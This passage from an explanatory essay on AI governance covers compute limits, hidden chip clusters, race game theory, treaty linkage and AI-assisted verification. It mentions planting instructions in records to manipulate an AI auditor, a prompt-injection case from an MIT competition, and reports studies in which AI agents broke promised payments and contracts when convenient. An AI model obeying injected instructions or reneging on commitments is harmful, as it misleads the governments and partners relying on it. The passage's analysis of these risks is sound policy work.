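Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the two countries could persuade most other states to join and stop the rest. This is plausible for small states that import all their chips. But the companies that would have to stop selling are mostly in neither country. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which has two of the main memory makers, would all have to cooperate, so the smallest workable group is probably closer to five governments than two.

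Taiwan is the hardest of these, because China claims it and would object to treating it as a separate state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States, although it isn't a member of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. It could accept a compute limit in the same way.

The nuclear treaty also shows that a few states can escape a nearly global limit. It has 191 members and gets much of the credit for keeping the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea left and built its own. Four exceptions among nearly 200 states is a good result for ordinary arms control, but it would be a failure if one uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.

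Even an incomplete deal could provide more time. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. That time might be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but MIRI's team expects that work to take much longer.

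### Hidden chips

A company that can't train a large model at home may try to do so abroad. MIRI's draft would limit this leakage by requiring approval before anyone moves chips and by tracking new ones from the factory onwards. It would control chip-making equipment even more strictly, because a factory can supply a country for many years. Otherwise, a state could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

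Existing chips are a more immediate problem. The next table shows the estimated time hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach the 10²⁴ ceiling, assuming each chip works as efficiently as in MIRI's 16-chip example.

| H100s in the cluster | Cost of the chips at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How hard it would be to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 years | Very hard, and no need to declare it |
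| 100 | $3 million | 4 months | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | $310 million | About 1 day | Probably fairly easy |

The assessments of difficulty are based on estimates by Scher and colleagues, who think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s but are much less sure about 1,000. A smuggler with $31 million of chips could therefore break the limit in less than two weeks and might escape detection.

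Breaking this limit wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous system, because some ordinary models in 2025 used more computing power than it allows. A training run 100 times larger would take the 1,000 hidden chips more than three years, giving inspectors and whistleblowers much longer to find them. But that margin shrinks as developers learn to do more with each chip.

### How fast efficiency gains weaken a limit

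Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, developers could match a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train using only 10²². They could then train it in a week on sixteen H100s, without approval. The members could keep lowering the ceiling, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers.

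The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more efficient. This makes outsiders more important, because a state can't stop an idea that a foreign researcher has posted online as easily as it can stop a shipment of chips at its border.

Recent evidence suggests progress may have sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

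Efficiency is not necessarily improving seven times faster, because loss also falls when a company uses more computing power, and the overall trend doesn't separate the two causes. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks better use of computing power is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a limit based on operations alone is becoming outdated faster than MIRI assumed.

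In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offered a less alarming explanation. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use well before. If so, much of the jump was one company catching up, and outsiders shouldn't expect a similar jump every year.

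Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency more directly. They trained small models using combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is slower than MIRI's estimate, but the gains came from public methods and data, so outsiders could use them without stealing anything.

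Small experiments may miss some of the progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. This helps the case for a two-state deal, because an outsider with few chips would benefit less than a leading company from the same discovery, and not at all from one that matters only at an enormous scale the outsider can't reach.

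Even slow efficiency gains put a time limit on such a deal. If an outsider has a tenth of the computing power that a dangerous system needs and never gets another chip, its existing chips will be enough in 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually. At Patel and Han's rate, it will take about 3.6 years.

### Limiting the result instead of the computing power

A limit on loss would account for efficiency automatically, because it would apply to how good a model is rather than how much computation went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for making loss a shared measure that could inform safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Developers could agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

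In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures and discussing the drawbacks. One is that loss doesn't measure reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that later training produced nearly all of the progress in that time. MIRI's draft does count reinforcement learning towards its limit.

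A loss limit also does little about states that haven't signed. Inspectors can look for a hidden data centre by its size and power use, but they can't measure the loss of a model they have never seen. A loss limit might work well between companies or governments that already cooperate, with a compute limit as a cruder check on everyone else.

### Is the race a prisoners' dilemma?

Many people doubt that even the United States and China could agree to stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that an arms-control deal would be extremely unstable because a country that fell a few months behind might never catch up. Each side would want to race whether or not the other did, as in a prisoners' dilemma. Others reply that a country gains nothing by winning the race if the AI it builds kills its people.

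A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing is worth −10. The first superintelligence may cause a catastrophe, which is worth −90 to both states. If neither races, both get 0, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives a state's average result when the chance of catastrophe is 5% and when it is 20%.

| What the two states do | Result with a 5% risk | Result with a 20% risk |
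|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state races | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other state races | −14 | −26 |

With a 5% risk, the game is a prisoners' dilemma, because a state does better by racing no matter what the other does. With a 20% risk, a state still prefers to race if the other is racing, but it prefers to hold back if the other holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but may each chase a hare if they don't trust the other to help.

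The game changes when the risk passes

*W*/(*W* + *D*),

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from a catastrophe. In the example, this is 10/100, or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, it would be only 1%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, so reasonable people could disagree about which game the two countries are playing.

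Aschenbrenner's worry about falling behind doesn't affect this formula, but it makes trust more important. With a 20% risk, a state in the example should hold back if it thinks the other is less than about 56% likely to race. If losing were worth −50 instead of −10, that threshold would fall to about 29%. So a state that badly fears losing may race even though it would prefer that nobody did.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If one thinks it is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will race. The second wanted to avoid a race, but it will then race too, because it would rather get −18 than −26.

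### What this means for a two-state deal

In a prisoners' dilemma, both states need a way to detect and punish cheating. Fearon's model of enforcement relies on the victim being able to respond once it notices the cheating. If the cheater has already built a superintelligence, the victim may have no chance to respond. The states would therefore have to catch violations while a project still consisted of chips and half-trained models.

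In a stag hunt, neither state wants to cheat if it is confident that the other won't, so a deal doesn't strictly need punishments. But an AI mediator can't create that confidence just by passing on promises. A state that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to hold back, so it has a reason to promise restraint too. The two states would still need to inspect each other's data centres.

A third state can ruin the deal under either reading. Even if the United States and China fully trust each other, each may start racing again if it expects a third state to win while they wait. This is less likely if that state is years behind, so the concentration of chips helps a two-state deal and efficiency gains hurt it.

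Nobody can tell which game the countries are playing from the race alone, since both models predict a race if neither side trusts the other. Trump's public position fits either model. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he refused in early October, when he also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. He might have believed the risk was small, or taken it seriously but doubted that China would hold back.

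### Deals that two states can sign anyway

Only days earlier, Trump had agreed to a more modest deal with China. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries planned to hold talks about the technology by November. The deal also included a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Stan (2026) described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

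Like a crisis hotline, the incident channel is useful even if no other state joins. A warning about an escaped AI agent is just as valuable if a third country builds a huge data centre.

In November, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government explained how this would work. Such a rule could still make an accidental war between the two countries less likely, even if no other country adopted it. They might be reluctant to apply it in conflicts with states that let machines decide faster, but they could still follow it with each other.

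An AI mediator could help both governments work out the missing details: which malfunctions to report, how quickly to report them and how much to reveal about the system that failed. One government might care most about speed and the other about keeping technical details secret, so they could trade. Neither would have to reveal how close it was to superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues suggest further measures the two countries could take before a full compute limit. The countries could warn each other before very large training runs, share confidential information about their most powerful systems, or promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids. Each measure could reduce the danger of a misunderstanding, although a promise about cyberattacks would be hard to check because attackers can hide their identity.

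Mutual inspection is harder to agree on because inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. It could still be worth the risk if each government learned that its rival was less advanced than it had feared, since both could then spend less on keeping up. But an inspection could also reveal that one side was far ahead, which might make the other race harder. The two governments could begin with a few commercial data centres, where they would have less to hide, before admitting inspectors to any facility their armed forces use.

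## Can two-party deals be built up into an agreement that needs many states?

Even if the United States and China inspected each other's data centres, every other state could keep building its own. The two governments would then need to expand a working two-party deal to many more members. They could offer other states a benefit on condition that they join, promise restraint only if enough others do the same, or hope that other states copy what worked for the first pair.

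### Making trade depend on contributing

Linkage means making cooperation on one issue conditional on cooperation on another. In 2018, French president Emmanuel Macron proposed a simple form of it at the United Nations, urging countries to sign no more trade deals with powers that don't respect the Paris Agreement on climate change. Trade suits linkage because a country can close its market to one partner and keep it open to the rest.

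Barrett and Dannenberg combine their models of trade and a global public good. Countries that sign the linked agreement contribute to the public good, trade freely with each other and put tariffs on everyone else. Outsiders don't contribute, and they put tariffs on the members in return. The table shows what a country gets in a group of five. Free trade with a partner is worth 3 when the gains from trade are large and 1 when they are small, while a tariff war is worth 0 to either country.

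| Other countries that join | Member, large gains | Outsider, large gains | Member, small gains | Outsider, small gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 17 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |

Without linkage, a country always does 3 better by not contributing. With linkage and large gains from trade, it does better by joining once three others have joined. This is a tipping point, because each new member makes staying out less attractive for the rest. With small gains, joining pays only if all four of the others join. In general, joining pays when the number of other members is above

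(*N* − 1)/2 + *s*/(2(*b* − *c*)),

where *N* is the number of countries, *s* is what a country saves by not contributing, and *b* and *c* are the values of free trade and a tariff war with one partner. This gives 2.5 for large gains and 3.5 for small ones. If the result is more than *N* − 1, even full membership isn't worth joining, and linkage can't help.

The free-rider problem has become a coordination problem with two stable outcomes. If all five countries join, each gets 22 in the version with large gains, compared with 17 if none joins.

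The tipping point is always more than half the number of other countries, because that is the first part of the formula. Two of the five countries therefore can't start the process by themselves. If they try and nobody follows, they get 7 each and the three outsiders get 15 each, for a total of 59, down from 85 before the attempt. The gains from trade were safe in separate pairs, but with linkage they depend on reaching a threshold. Real countries differ in size, though, so two very large markets might be enough to pass that threshold.

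### Why retaliation matters so much

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would put tariffs on countries outside it. His analysis assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that anyone would keep such a promise, since countries refrain from tariffs mainly because they expect their partners to retaliate.

Whether outsiders can retaliate makes a great difference to a pair. Suppose that a country putting a one-sided tariff on a partner gets 3.5 from that relationship, and the partner loses 2. If outsiders can't retaliate, the first two members each get 17.5, slightly more than the 17 they had before. A third country would then get 19 by joining and 11 by staying out, so the rest would soon follow, and a two-party deal could start the whole agreement. If outsiders do retaliate, the first two members get 7 each,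 less than they had before.

A friendlier method would be to lower tariffs for members and leave tariffs on outsiders unchanged. But tariffs between most countries were already low when Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in 2019, so lowering them offered much less leverage than raising them.

AI could help countries plan a linked agreement by estimating the tipping point, which goods outsiders would find hardest to sell elsewhere, and how each outsider would retaliate. But members would still have to bear the cost of retaliation, even if they knew exactly what it would be. And if they believe that three countries are enough to reach the tipping point when it takes four, they will start a trade war without gaining anything.

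### Who should decide to link?

Barrett and Dannenberg tested this game on students at two German universities. The main comparison used 400 students in groups of five, with 20 groups in each version. Each group first played five rounds with trade and the public good kept separate. It then voted four times on whether to link them, and played five more rounds after each vote. The students handed in red or black cards and never saw the words "trade" or "public good". Each point they earned was worth 4 cents.

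In the unilateral version, one vote was enough to link the two issues for everybody, and players were still free to choose their actions afterwards. In the multilateral version, linking the issues required three votes out of five when the gains from trade were large and four when they were small. Those who had voted for linking then had to contribute for the next five rounds.

| Gains from trade | Decision to link | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Contributions in linked groups, first vote | Contributions in linked groups, last vote |
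|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Unilateral | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Large | Multilateral | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Small | Unilateral | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| Small | Multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Groups tried linkage sooner when one player could impose it, but they coordinated less often. Few groups recovered from a bad start. In 15 of the 18 cases where coordination failed, the group kept failing or gave up on linkage.

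When the gains from trade were small, groups earned more under the multilateral rule. After the last vote, they averaged about 13 points a round, compared with just under 12 under the unilateral rule. When the gains were large, earnings did not differ significantly overall, because the time multilateral groups lost before linking offset their better coordination. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases.

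A majority vote wasn't enough by itself. Barrett and Dannenberg also tested a version in which players who had voted to link could still choose not to contribute, and it did no better than the unilateral version. In the published study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), they conclude that success requires both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

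It is odd that so many multilateral groups waited. In theory, a player can't lose by voting to link, because nothing changes unless enough others vote the same way, and if they do, the remaining players have good reason to contribute. But in the questionnaire afterwards, multilateral players who had never tried linkage expected their partners to behave much the same with or without it. An AI adviser could help by showing each government how the threshold changes the others' incentives.

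### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol combined a threshold with a trade ban. It was to take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, together accounting for two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of the controlled chemicals. According to *Article 4*, the trade clause published by the United Nations Environment Programme, members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The clause also provided for a ban on importing products that contain the chemicals, potentially including refrigerators.

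The clause is more precise than a general tariff in two ways. A state that hasn't joined can still trade if the members find that it fully complies with the limits, so the penalty is for failing to comply rather than failing to sign. And a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so joining once doesn't guarantee lasting access to every market.

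Some statistical evidence suggests that the trade ban worked. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) uses the dates when countries ratified the protocol to estimate whether each ratification sped up or delayed the others. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early members caused others to join, and that the trade restriction was the reason.

But the case was easy if Barrett is right that every industrial country would have wanted to phase out these chemicals even if no other country acted. The trade ban was also narrow, and cutting a country off from a few chemicals gives it less reason to retaliate than taxing everything it exports. Restrictions on selling AI chips to states that reject a compute limit would resemble the ozone ban, since they would withhold what the treaty controls. But they would affect a much larger industry, and an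 excluded state could respond by withholding minerals that chipmakers need.

### Promises that take effect together

The ozone treaty's threshold is an example of a conditional commitment, in which each state binds itself only if enough others do. A state can sign without worrying that it will be left to act alone.

Suppose ten states face the earlier public-good choice, in which each contribution costs 5 and gives 2 to every state. If a treaty binds nobody until all ten sign, no state can free ride, because a single refusal stops the treaty from taking effect. Each state gets 20 if all ten sign and 5 if one refuses. But if the treaty needs only nine signatures, each state would again prefer that the other nine sign without it.

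If the treaty requires all ten signatures, one hostile or paralysed government can block it. As in Barrett's model, the threat to abandon the treaty if one state refuses isn't very believable, because the other nine would do better to sign a new one without that state. A state that expects this may choose to refuse.

As *Earth stewardship* points out, this kind of free riding would become a coordination problem if every nation preferred to do its part once a majority had committed. A threshold clause can't create that preference, but linkage can, because it penalizes nations that stay out. This may be why thresholds and trade bans work well together.

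A threshold also doesn't make the promises ambitious. The Paris Agreement took effect in 2016, after 55 countries with 55% of the world's emissions joined, but each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports Barrett's view that the accord doesn't give countries the assurance they need.

A treaty can have more than one threshold. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the ozone treaty to a group of refrigerants with a strong warming effect, which are to be cut by more than 80% over 30 years. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2017) reported that the amendment had passed the 20 ratifications it needed to take effect within about 13 months. Its ban on trade with non-members is to start only in 2033, and only if at least 70 parties have ratified. A small group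 could therefore begin without having to impose the trade ban on most of the world straight away.

### Matching everyone's conditions

States could also set their own thresholds. Suppose five governments would accept a limit on a dangerous activity, but two require at least three members in total, one requires four, and two require all five. No group smaller than five satisfies all its members, so if each government waits for the others to sign, none will. A mediator that had heard all five conditions in confidence could announce that they would all be met if the five governments signed at once.

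AI could be good at working out which states would join an agreement together, especially if their conditions are complicated. A government might be willing to join if both of its neighbours do, or if four large economies do and inspections begin first. Diplomats would struggle to check every combination for 50 states.

The result can be fragile. If one of the last two governments says it needs six members, the agreement among the five collapses. That government may really need six, or it may be looking for an excuse to stay out while the others go ahead, and the mediator can't easily tell which is true. Dixit and Olson's argument about voluntary participation also implies that the government might not come to the talks at all.

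Governments may also want an agreement but disagree about its terms. One may propose that every country cut its emissions by the same percentage, while another wants the same limit per person. Both might prefer either rule to no treaty, yet fail to settle on one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that greater bargaining skill doesn't solve this problem. To choose between two acceptable rules, the parties need another rule, and they may disagree about that too. The article is about AI systems and their developers, but states face the same difficulty.

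It also suggests that ignorance can help, because negotiators who don't know which version of a deal favours them have less reason to hold out for a particular one. An AI adviser that tells every ministry exactly what it would gain under each rule removes that advantage. States might therefore do better to agree on the rule before doing the detailed calculations.

### What AI agents did with their own contracts

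States also have to keep the conditional promises they make. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write contracts that a game then enforced. Two copies of the same model each tried to cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so on many boards they had to help each other. A player earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over, but scored nothing if it didn't reach the goal.

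Without contracts, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. On average, the six models failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they came due. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Chinese Qwen models.

In another version, the agents first negotiated which squares each would supply chips for, and a separate AI model turned their agreement into code. The game then transferred the chips automatically. A player without enough chips to fulfill the agreement lost its whole score. These contracts raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

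Contracts written in ordinary language worked less well than coded ones. An AI judge reread the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal 46% of the time with an ordinary-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. The problem seems to have been the agents' behavior rather than the judge. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed fewer extra trades, apparently because they thought the contract had already dealt with everything.

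Some boards let one player reach the goal alone while the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on these boards and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. A powerful state with little need of a treaty is like the stronger player. Perfect enforcement would make the other side's promises reliable, but the powerful state might still gain too little to make signing worthwhile.

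These results come from a simple two-player game, and the models were small or are now old. But newer work found similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tested AI agents on contracts they had to carry out over time. The agents negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple program that made concessions by a fixed rule. They left out clauses for events that might change the deal and broke their contracts when convenient. The researchers concluded that AI agents will need real institutional incentives to comply.

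### What could replace the game's enforcement?

No higher authority can force a government to keep a treaty. Software can enforce only the parts of a treaty that it controls, such as a payment from a shared account or access to a rented data centre, so it can't make a parliament close a coal plant.

States could pay deposits, which would give software something to control. In the ten-state example, a state that breaks its promise to contribute saves 3. If it would also lose a deposit of 4, it does better to keep the promise. The software could hold all ten deposits, return them if too few states signed, and pay a cheater's deposit to the others.

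Some person or institution still has to control the account, and a government that dislikes a ruling may pressure whoever does. A deposit large enough to restrain a great power in an arms race would also be very hard to collect. And a deposit only makes members keep their promises, since a state that never signed has no deposit to lose.

### Confidential verification, step by step

A pair of states can also try to make its agreement easier for others to adopt. The first pair has to write the treaty, train inspectors and find out which tests work, but later pairs, or a larger group, can reuse much of this. A way to check compliance without exposing secrets would be one of the most useful things to pass on.

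Suppose two states have each promised not to train AI models above a certain size, and one wants to check a data centre in the other. Its inspectors would learn a lot from the computer logs, but the logs also contain commercial and military secrets. An AI auditor could read them instead.

The two governments would choose the AI model together and agree on the exact questions it would answer, such as whether any training run since the last inspection had broken the limit. They would install identical copies of the model on a sealed computer with no outside connection. The inspected state would then load its records. The model would compare them with other evidence, such as the building's electricity use and the number of chips installed, and request any records that seemed to be missing. It would give both governments the same short report, perhaps only "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence".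 Finally, the governments would erase or destroy the computer's memory.

Every step has problems that nobody has fully solved. The inspected state supplies the records, so it could leave out a hidden cluster or forge the logs. Physical sensors would help, but the state could tamper with those too. It could also hide instructions in the records to manipulate the auditor, as the prompt-injecting entrant in the MIT competition did to rival negotiators. Either side might have secretly trained the model to ignore certain evidence. The hardware could leak information, and even a one-word answer reveals something if the other side can keep choosing new questions.

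The auditor would also have to be extremely reliable. Suppose one data centre in 1,000 is cheating, and the auditor catches 95% of cheaters but wrongly accuses 1% of honest sites. Only about 9% of its accusations would be correct. The states could treat an accusation as a reason to send human inspectors rather than as proof. But an inspection would reveal some of the secrets the auditor was supposed to protect, and a state could provoke false alarms to get its inspectors inside.

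Two states could begin with something less sensitive, such as checking fish catches against harbour records. They could plant false entries to see whether the auditor finds them, then publish its error rate. A third state would have good reason to trust a method that had passed such tests for several years.

### Why a proven method may not spread

A trusted inspection method lowers the cost of joining an agreement, but a state gains from joining only if the benefit exceeds the remaining cost. Suppose inspections cost a state 4 if it develops the method itself and 1 if it copies one. If two states would each gain 3 from an inspected fishing agreement before inspection costs, copying a method turns a net loss of 1 into a net gain of 2, so they will sign. But a state deciding whether to contribute to the public good above still does 3 better by staying out, even though copying the method reduces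 its total cost of joining from 7 to 4.

Naval safety shows how a two-party agreement can spread. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on conduct at sea. Britain signed a similar one with Moscow in 1986, and West Germany, France, Canada and Italy had done so by the end of 1989. Their ships met Soviet ships too, so each had its own reason to copy the rules. In 2014, more than 20 Pacific navies, including those of the United States, China and Russia, adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters at sea. The code applied the same basic idea to a much larger group, though it wasn't simply an extension of the 1972 agreement.

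The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty didn't spread this way, although its inspections were far more thorough. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 by 1991, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

In 2007, the United States and Russia called on other countries to join their treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. No country joined beyond the former Soviet republics that had already inherited the treaty's obligations. China would have had to give up most of its missiles, while the two original members could keep their long-range missiles and those based on ships and aircraft. Better inspections would not have changed this. The United States left the treaty in 2019, blaming a banned Russian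 missile, and American officials also complained that China was free to build such weapons.

The history of chemical weapons suggests that a successful pair may also need multilateral talks that are already under way. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stockpiles and let inspectors visit, and in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had. The 1990 agreement never took effect, but it helped diplomats finish a global ban they had been negotiating in Geneva for years. The resulting Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, after 65 countries had ratified it, and now has more than 190 members.

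The treaty also barred members, from 2000, from trading certain industrial chemicals with countries outside it. American chemical companies feared losing exports if the United States stayed out, so they lobbied the Senate to ratify it. They would have had much less reason to lobby if the two powers had shown that inspections worked but the treaty had not restricted trade.
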